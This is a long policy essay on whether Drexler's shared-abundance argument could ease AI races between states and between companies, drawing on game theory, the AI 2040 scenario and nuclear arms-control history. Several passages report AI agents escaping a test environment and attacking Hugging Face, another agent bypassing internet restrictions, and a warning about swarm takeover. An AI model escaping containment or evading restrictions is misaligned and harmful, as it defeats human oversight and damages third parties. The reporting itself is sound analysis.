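A government can also share AI directly. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, lists three ways to do this: providing resources such as computing power or data, widening access to AI systems, and passing on some of the money AI earns. If a country uses AI systems over the internet, the supplier can cut it off within hours, but a country with chips on its own territory can keep using them until they wear out, as long as the supplier can't switch them off remotely.

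*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for penalizing countries that break the rules. An international body would certify countries that met agreed safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If a country could also lose its certificate for breaking a promise to share, a leading country that kept the gains for itself would lose foreign markets. That could deter a leader that sells a lot abroad, but not one that could prosper without exports.

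COVAX is a recent example of a promise to share that fell short. The World Health Organization and two vaccine partnerships set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for countries worldwide, so that people wouldn't have to wait because their governments were poor. It planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. Rich countries had ordered most of the early supply directly from manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money. India, where COVAX's largest supplier was based, then held back exports during a severe wave of infections at home.

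COVAX fell short mainly because it had no factories, too little early cash and no power to stop governments from putting their own citizens first. It still partly worked, delivering nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories by the time it closed in 2023. Governments gave doses away much more readily once they had plenty, as Drexler would expect. But plenty came too late for many people, and a country might likewise still be waiting for its share of AI during the most dangerous years.

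Benefit sharing can also increase dependence. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues that sharing may reinforce the concentration of power, because poorer countries want control over AI while the major powers use sharing to compete with each other. If a country's hospitals run on another country's AI, they benefit from it, but the supplying country can then threaten to cut off access.

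### Building it together

If several countries built the most advanced AI jointly, none would have to rely on another's generosity for its share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends copying Intelsat, an organisation that a group of countries founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. Members owned it roughly in proportion to how much they used it. The United States started with about 61 per cent and later accepted a limit of 40 per cent on its votes. Countries that could not have launched a satellite themselves owned part of the system and used it for decades, until Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

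Intelsat worked partly because the United States continued to need its partners. A telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, so an American network that no other country joined would have been nearly useless. An AI system, however, can be extremely useful to a country that doesn't share it.

Another model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which publishes its results. This is a very secure way to share knowledge because nobody can take back a published result. Access to the machines can be withdrawn, however, as when CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

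Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that a small group of democracies found a joint project and that members ban the most advanced AI training outside it. Votes would depend on investment, with the United States holding 52 per cent. That majority might persuade the United States to join, but it would also let it outvote everyone else. Its partners would be protected mainly by spreading the computing power and control of the finished models among several countries, so that the United States couldn't easily run the system alone. The plan does less for China, the rival most likely to race, than for America's allies, because China would not be a founder.

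A much bolder joint project failed in 1946. The American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous part of nuclear technology, starting with uranium mines. The American report behind his plan had recommended spreading the authority's plants across many countries. If one state seized the plants on its territory, other states would still have plants on theirs, and everyone would know that the first state had broken the agreement.

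The Baruch Plan failed largely because neither side would trust the other first. The United States offered to give up its bombs only after international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it opened its territory to inspectors, and it refused to give up its veto over punishments. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it was never adopted. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb. A share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy did not persuade Stalin to accept even a temporary American monopoly on bombs.

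### Data centres as hostages

In 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* revived the idea of placing dangerous equipment where rivals can reach it. The year-by-year scenario recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's four principles: slow down, make AI research transparent, let more companies and countries catch up, and make progress reversible if the deal collapses.

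The plan is clearest about how it would divide computing power. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would go from 80 per cent of the world's computing power before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, China from 8 to 20 per cent, and everyone else from 12 to 45 per cent. The United States would give up a large part of its relative advantage, but its total computing power would keep growing.

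The plan is vaguer about wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, says that countries other than the United States and China would get data centres, access to AI and a share of future wealth in return for following the rules. It says this offer "isn't strictly necessary", because those countries can't do much with AI on their own. Their share would therefore be close to a gift. Within countries, a citizens' dividend would rise from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices.

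China's share would have much stronger protection. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in a place such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission. China would put its own data centres somewhere like Canada, on the same terms. Either side could destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the agreement. The scenario's name for this is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The arrangement resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, except that each side deliberately makes its own machines easy to hit.

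This gives a follower far more leverage than a pledge or a shareholding would, but the follower might not use it. Forethought points out that if the United States cheated and China responded, both would lose their data centres, and probably their chip factories and robots too. By then the United States might have copied its best models elsewhere. Each country would also still have some computing power in storage, split in the old proportions, so China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. China might well race instead of responding in this way.

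Such a drastic punishment also does little to stop small breaches. Suppose the follower has 200 units and retaliation would leave it with 20. It would do better to accept a cut to 180 than to retaliate, and the leader knows this. The leader could then cut a little more the next year. To protect its whole share, the follower would need smaller punishments too, such as switching off a few buildings for a week.

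*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related objection, that the plan covers the destruction of data centres at length but says almost nothing about how governments would settle disagreements before that. In one episode the two presidents "bargain and threaten", and governments generally ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, with nations weighted by bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the status quo and that he would welcome a better procedure. He may be right about the danger from AI itself, but a follower would be relying on its bargaining power to keep its share, when it had hoped to rely on the deal instead.

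The plan's own supporters don't expect it to be very secure. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

### Exchanging a little at a time

Rivals could exchange benefits in small steps instead of relying on one huge act of trust. For example, the leader might release some chips after the follower opened a data centre to inspectors. *AI 2040* includes a similar arrangement, in which both countries would raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same time and rate, and inspectors from each would check the other's data centres. Its planners think they could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips.

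Small steps work while both sides still want the later ones. Suppose each step is worth 10 to the leader, and cheating would gain it 25 but end the exchange. With five steps left, cooperation is worth 50, so the leader should keep going. With two left, cooperation is worth only 20, so the leader should cheat. If the follower expects this, it will stop before the last two steps, which gives the leader a reason to cheat even earlier. The exchange can easily break down this way unless nobody knows when it will end, or unless each step gives the follower something it can keep.

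Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States could reverse its steps more easily than Iran could. Before most sanctions ended, Iran sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges. President Trump left the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to its limits. He restored all the American sanctions within six months, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

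The inspections under the Iran nuclear deal worked well, and everybody knew at once that the United States had left the deal. But knowing this didn't give Iran a way to make the United States keep its promise. Verification helps a weaker party mainly when it also has a way to respond to a violation.

### An income or the means to defend it

A guaranteed income can make people rich without making them secure. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend that would share the proceeds of AI if work stopped providing most people's income. Such a dividend could end poverty, but its recipients would depend on whoever paid it.

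Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares how much control different arrangements would give citizens. A basic income gives them money but no say over the machines that produce it. A public wealth fund or capital of their own gives them some say as owners. At the extreme, each citizen would own equipment fitted with a shutdown device, so nobody else could profit from it without the owner's consent. Countries have a similar range of options, from receiving a yearly payment to having their own power stations, chips and air defences.

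In 1994, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The assurances didn't stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014. Keeping the weapons might not have protected Ukraine either, because it had never had full control of them.

People can also lose a share by selling it. *AI 2040*'s epilogue gives everyone claims on resources in space and lets people trade them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this with Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control. It suggests making the claims impossible to sell or borrow against. That would stop people from giving up their claims in a bad year, but a stronger party could still take them.

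Smaller powers could try to build their own advanced AI. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries outside the United States and China could train competitive models within a few years if they pooled their computing power, although they would need much more investment to keep up. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. Even a model somewhat worse than the best would give them an alternative if a leader cut off access.

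### Sharing power without spreading danger

The leader can make its promise hardest to revoke by handing over the capability itself. A commentary from LawAI points out that copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so the United States and China could each give the other every new leading model and neither would stay ahead. Neither could take back a model it had sent, but each would have to keep sending new ones, and a model is of limited use without chips to run it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

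Unfortunately, a capability that can protect a follower can often do a great deal of harm as well. Suppose every state or company with a dangerous system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe by accident or on purpose. With two of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 18 per cent. With twenty, it is 87 per cent. (These numbers are only an illustration, and good safeguards could make them much lower.)

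Governments have faced this problem with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to help with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), an interview about *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo likens the treaty to his plan because in both the leading power restrains itself to get a deal. He thinks the leading power has more reason to do so with AI, since its own systems could turn on it.

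The treaty has partly worked. About thirty countries now generate nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps poorer ones use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, and far fewer states have nuclear weapons than many feared in the 1960s. But the nuclear powers still have their weapons, and suppliers still decide who gets the most sensitive equipment. Suppliers became stricter after 1974, when India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Members have therefore received many of the benefits of nuclear technology, but much less of the independence that would come from making their own fuel.

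*AI 2040* leans towards sharing capability, but Forethought worries about what would happen if the agreement broke down. During the pause, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten-thousandfold by 2040. *AI 2040* itself estimates that if the agreement broke down in 2033, a runaway burst of AI progress would happen about 25 times faster than it would have without the deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040. Many more companies and countries would also be able to start one. Forethought prefers to begin by limiting chips and improving software slowly, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy them.

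An off switch would make shared AI safer, but whoever held it could also use it to take the benefits away. One compromise is to require several countries, such as five out of seven, to agree before anyone can use the switch. The leader then couldn't cut off a follower by itself, but the group could still stop a dangerous project. The follower would only have to trust that the leader couldn't bribe or frighten four of the others.

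It would also help if the leader first shared capabilities that protect a country without threatening others much. Vaccine factories, spare power stations and secure software make a country harder to blackmail, and the leader loses little safety by sharing them. They wouldn't guarantee a follower a quarter of the new wealth, but they might let it survive a broken promise, which would give it less reason to strike first.

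## Does the argument hold for competing AI companies?

A Paretotopian deal should be easier for companies than for states. If a company falls behind in AI and a rival has signed a contract to share profits or computing power with it, a court can enforce that contract. States lack this protection. Companies also don't have to worry that a competitor will invade them.

Competition law forbids many of the deals that competing AI companies might want. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and executives who divide up a market with their rivals can go to prison. Two companies that agreed to split the gains from AI could be running an illegal cartel, even though diplomats would welcome the same agreement between two states.

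Even an agreement to slow down is legally risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see one as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that the laws protecting joint research offer only partial cover.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had made an illegal pact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down alone or asking the government for rules. A company that is willing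 to hold back only when its rivals do needs them to slow down together.

### Shareholders and founders

Drexler's arithmetic works only if each party values a second fortune less than its first. This doesn't describe most shareholders in a large company well. A pension fund invested in a thousand companies loses little if one fails, so it wants each of them to take any gamble that raises profits on average. Its utility is therefore close to linear. With a thousandfold expansion, linear utility lowers the chance of success at which a grab breaks even from 92 per cent to 56 per cent.

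Bankruptcy can make shareholders bolder still, because it leaves some of the losses to lenders. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 billion and owes $60 billion, so its shareholders' stake is worth $40 billion. If it makes a bet with equal chances of doubling its assets and losing them all, the shareholders end up with either $140 billion or nothing, an average of $70 billion. On average, the bet creates no value but moves $30 billion from the lenders to the shareholders.

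Investors who own stakes in several rivals have a reason to be more careful. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth $1 trillion, and one can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent by skipping safety tests, but this adds a 2 per cent risk of a disaster that destroys the prize. Skipping the tests raises the expected winnings of somebody who owns only that company from $500 billion to $588 billion, but lowers those of somebody who owns both companies from $1 trillion to $980 billion. A disaster that hit the whole economy would also damage the investor's other holdings.

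It isn't clear that such investors restrain companies. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that overlapping ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent, but other economists dispute this. If the estimate is right, investors with enough influence to calm a dangerous race could also raise prices for customers.

Founders may care more about control than their investors do. According to OpenAI, Elon Musk asked in 2017 for majority ownership and control of the organisation, and left after the other founders refused. Noam Wasserman (2017) studied 6,130 American start-ups and found that those whose founders kept control of the board or the top job tended to be worth less. This may be because some founders give up money for control, but it may also be because struggling companies find it harder to attract outside managers. Only one person can run the leading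 AI company, so a founder who wants that more than money has little reason to settle for a share of the gains.

### Five conditions for holding back together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early account of when AI companies might cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They argued that the usual incentives to make safe products are weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how risky a complex system is and because much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A careful company may also lose the advantages of being first, such as early access to scarce chips and researchers. (They acknowledged that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research.)

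Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. The scores below are rough judgements of the industry in late 2026.

| Factor | What it means | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Developers expect each other to cooperate | Poor |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if they cooperate | Middling |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates and others don't | Good for short delays, poor for long ones |
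| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting others' restraint | Poor |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if none cooperates | Good, and rising |

Companies distrust each other partly because they can't see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that evaluators aren't getting all of that access because the companies have intellectual property to protect. The evaluators' independence is also a concern, since Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

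The shared upside gets only a middling score because the companies expect to get most of it whether or not they cooperate. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Cooperation might make that wealth safer, but no company thinks it needs its rivals' cooperation to pursue it.

A company's exposure depends on how long it waits. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, but the rise isn't a clean measure of their reaction because, as a critic points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, funds that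 track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the newly listed shares at that day's close. A company that stopped for a year while its rivals kept going, however, might never catch up.

The temptation to exploit a rival's restraint is growing because AI now helps build better AI, which can turn a small lead into a larger one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

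An incident in July 2026 made the shared downside much easier to imagine. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Such a disaster would probably bring lawsuits and strict regulation for every AI company, though most of the damage would fall on other people.

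### A race against safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without being forced to. In their model, each company chooses how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change that speed at any time. Safety improves at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when the better of the two AIs exceeds the level that safety research can handle, and a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

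A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace themselves to match safety, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they face no danger. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to growth. A yearly risk of losing everything cancels that benefit if it is equally large. So for two firms that are level with each other and with safety, pacing is worth at least as much as racing only if

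effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

In the model, the yearly risk can rise as the firms get further ahead of safety. The effective hazard is the constant yearly risk that would give an endless race the same value. Suppose safety improves at half of full speed. If joint progress raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, the effective hazard must reach 5 per cent a year before pacing is worthwhile. With profit growth of 20 per cent, the threshold is 10 per cent.

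Faster joint gains therefore make restraint harder in this model, which is almost the opposite of Drexler's conclusion. The overall size of the profits doesn't affect the threshold, because if every profit were a thousand times larger, a disaster would also destroy a thousand times as much. The threshold depends on how quickly profits rise as AI improves, because pacing means giving up some of that growth. The firms also maximise average profit, so they lack the diminishing utility that makes Drexler's parties cautious.

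There is also a higher threshold, (1 − *g*)*α*. Between the two thresholds, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race, much like states in an assurance game. Above the higher one, endless racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Here are some illustrative figures:

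| Own progress raises profit by (*α*) | Rival's progress lowers it by (*β*) | Speed of safety (*g*) | Pacing possible from a hazard of | Endless racing ruled out above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0.5 | 5% | 15% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% | 0.5 | 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.8 | 2% | 6% |

The third row is the most awkward for the Paretotopian argument. Each firm's progress harms the other less than in the first row, so the rivalry is milder and the gains are more widely shared. Yet the danger must be twice as great before the firms would agree to slow down, because racing has become more profitable for both. The last row is more encouraging. Moving engineers from improving AI to making it safe could both reduce the danger and lower the risk at which firms would agree to slow down.

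The strategy that sustains pacing requires a firm that is ahead to let its rival catch up. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered to do that, and smaller companies suspect that a slowdown would keep them from catching up. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models estimates that the institute's AI is about six months behind the leaders', and says that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Pacing may also fail if AI is already too far ahead of safety, because the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

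### Hidden capabilities

Companies usually know much more about their own unreleased models than their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and releasing it. A firm can break an agreement unnoticed during that time and has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds.

Pacing fails however short the delay is if the risk is below the lower threshold, and it can survive any delay if the risk is above the higher one. If the risk is between the two and also has a ceiling below the higher threshold, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. For example, in the first row of the table, the risk is constant above the safety level. If the firms discount future profits at 20 per cent a year, pacing can then survive a delay of about four years when the risk is 10 per cent a year, but only about eight months when it is 6 per cent.

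This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who could tell rivals about a breakthrough before its release. It also makes Musk's version of restraint look worrying. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release what they had developed. That might protect the public from some misuse while making it much harder for companies to trust each other.

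Fudenberg and Koh assume that an unreleased model is harmless, but most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running an internal research model. Hidden progress can therefore endanger everyone before any rival can respond.

### Promises to share

OpenAI once made two promises that resemble parts of the Paretotopian argument. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and in late 2026 it was still competing hard with Anthropic, which had perhaps the strongest claim to qualify.

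OpenAI also limited its investors' profits. From 2019 its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any returns above investors' limits would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. Like the Windfall Clause, this gave away only gains that seemed unlikely at the time. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the company, plus a right to more if the company's value rose enough. The non-profit may do better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, but it would have received a far larger share under the cap if OpenAI's profits became enormous.

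Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many good AI companies. He may have been right that investors would prefer rivals with no cap. If so, competition had made the promise harder to keep just as the wealth it covered was becoming more plausible.

Anthropic weakened a different promise in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy makes sense for a company that fears being exploited, but if every company reasons this way, at most one of them will pause.

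### The slowdown of 2026

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their main reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't agree on much else. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

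Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body that would test new models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

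Some companies also slowed down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on Astra, its next model, though it began releasing Astra in September. After another agent got past its internet restrictions later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

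Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research that makes AI more capable. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and nobody outside Anthropic could check the original training date.

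Customers would barely have noticed any of this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, shortly before it listed its shares. In early October, International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within two days of each other.

### Did danger or abundance cause the restraint?

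The companies themselves cite danger as the reason to slow down. Amodei's September essay begins with the abundance AI could create, but his two reasons for slowing down are that AI is beginning to improve itself and that agents attacked Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives AI's benefits as a reason not to stop. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which danger encourages restraint and faster joint gains discourage it.

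The timing of OpenAI's pauses also suggests that fear prompted them, since they came soon after frightening incidents rather than after a new forecast of widespread wealth. But those incidents involved OpenAI's own agents, so fear of lawsuits and regulators could explain the pauses just as well as fear of a disaster that would hurt every company.

Caution can also benefit a company even if its rivals do nothing. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its lead. Karpf points out that it was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and a leader has a lot to gain from rules that keep companies in their current positions. But this motive explains Anthropic's support for a slowdown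 better than it explains why companies that were behind agreed.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Amodei's second essay by proposing limits on how much smarter than people AI systems could become. They wanted the whole industry to agree on safety rules, because otherwise a cautious company would lose out to reckless ones. Such rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but they wouldn't give the losers a share of what the winner earned.

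None of the leading companies had publicly offered its rivals such a share by early December 2026. This is some evidence that shared abundance wasn't what persuaded them to slow down. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's idea, because companies that made the offer might have had to defend it in court.

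## Can spreading the idea of shared abundance ease a race?

Drexler's argument can ease a race only if governments take it seriously, and in 2018 he thought they couldn't yet. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he said that "realistic" technologies, which physics and engineering allow, didn't overlap with "credible" ones, which officials are willing to discuss. He placed realistic AI outside the Overton window, the range of ideas a community treats as reasonable at a given time.

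Drexler suggests starting with milder versions that raise many of the same policy questions:

| What Drexler thinks is realistic | What officials could already discuss |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent-level AI services | Wide use of advanced AI |
| Production limited only by physics | Automation that can expand quickly |
| Energy on the scale of the solar system (10²⁶ watts) | Very cheap solar power |
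| Absolute defensive stability | Greater defensive stability |

Analysts from rival countries would work through these versions in track two talks, unofficial meetings whose participants can't commit their governments to anything. Their draft agreements would go into contingency plans, which officials could treat as unlikely to be needed and return to if events discredited existing policy. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that leaders need not endorse this work beforehand, as long as some groups inside their institutions see its value.

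Officials can believe the milder versions, but these give them much less reason to hold back and cooperate. If cheap solar power and better automation made the world only three times richer, for example, a party could find it worthwhile to try for nearly everything with a much lower chance of winning than it would need if the gains were larger.

The Overton window has moved since 2018, though perhaps not in the direction Drexler wanted. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, but also quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins SI wins". American leaders can evidently accept that AI will be enormously powerful without accepting that they should share it.

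### Why private agreement isn't enough

Even if two rival governments both came to prefer sharing to winning, they would still be in an assurance game, where each should race unless it thinks the other will probably hold back.

Suppose Beijing has been persuaded to share, but believes that Washington sees only a 40 per cent chance that it has. A China that still wanted to win would certainly race, so Beijing should expect Washington to race as a precaution, and should then race as well. Even if Washington has also been persuaded, and is fairly sure that Beijing has, Beijing should still race if it doesn't know this.

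Drexler recognises this requirement. He wants everyone to know that everyone else knows that cooperation would be better, which game theorists call common knowledge. But he also expects the idea to spread quietly, from analysts to advisers to decision-makers, and warns that complex ideas that spread casually "almost always round to false". He is probably right, but a government can't take much comfort from the idea if it doesn't know whether the few careful readers in the other country have passed it on. Leaders would eventually have to endorse it in public.

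The two states might not believe each other's promises of restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some assurance games, a player who intends to defect still wants the other player to cooperate. Likewise, a state that races does better if its rival holds back, so it would promise restraint whatever it planned to do. Gary Charness (2000) tested Aumann's point in the laboratory and found that messages often helped players cooperate anyway, but the players had only small sums at stake and no history of rivalry.

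Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing. Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a state can earn trust through gestures that an aggressive state would be unwilling to make. One of his examples is Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops. For AI, a comparable gesture might be to let a rival's inspectors into a large data centre before getting anything in return.

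### Coercive cooperation

Drexler's 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation* considers what to do if one side sees the opportunity and the other doesn't. The second side may not realise that stable defence is possible, its armed forces may be organised around winning, or it may expect to be cheated. Drexler thinks the first side should press the second to overcome these obstacles.

Much of the pressure would come from the arms race itself, which gets more dangerous and less predictable as development speeds up. Ordinary diplomacy could add to that pressure. Drexler also expects some of the rival's own analysts to want the same outcome, so he advises against a public confrontation that might make them look disloyal. He says the rival should be welcome to apply similar pressure in return.

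He wants this pressure to take the form of warnings rather than threats, a distinction he borrows from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A country gives a warning when it says it will defend its own territory, because it would have every reason to do so after an invasion. Saying it will use nuclear weapons to defend an ally is a threat, because it might prefer not to once the ally is attacked.

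Drexler's treatment of refusal is less convincing. He argues that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, the refusal signals potential hostile intent, and arming in response would be natural. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival has understood. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks its rival has a 20 per cent chance of being aggressive, and that an aggressive rival would certainly refuse. If a peaceful rival would refuse only one time in ten, a refusal raises that chance to 71 per cent. If a peaceful rival would refuse six times in ten, perhaps because it doubts the technology or fears inspectors, a refusal raises it only to 29 per cent. A government that overestimated how persuasive its offer was could therefore easily mistake a peaceful rival's doubts for hostility.

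### Scientists and the nuclear treaties

Nuclear arms control is the best precedent for Drexler's plan. In 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at the Pugwash conferences. They attended as individuals, although the Soviet scientists needed their government's permission.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) traced the idea of arms control to what he called an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. In the late 1950s, American strategists and scientists at places such as RAND, Harvard and MIT argued that enemies could remain enemies and still cooperate to make war less likely. Some of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and they later took their ideas to the Soviet Union in official and unofficial talks.

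The clearest case of a government changing its mind is Soviet policy on missile defence. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that building defences would lead the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders didn't accept this at first, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the Americans that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists who knew the American arguments helped bring this about. The Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to reach its leaders, but leaders who were persuaded could change policy quickly.

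Cost and power were also a large part of why both governments wanted to limit missile defences by 1972. The Soviet defences around Moscow worked badly, and missiles with several warheads would soon be able to overwhelm them. The United States had also begun building its own system, after the vice president broke a tie in the Senate, so Soviet leaders had reason to stop a contest they might lose. The scientists' ideas help explain why a limit on defences came to look like a gain in security.

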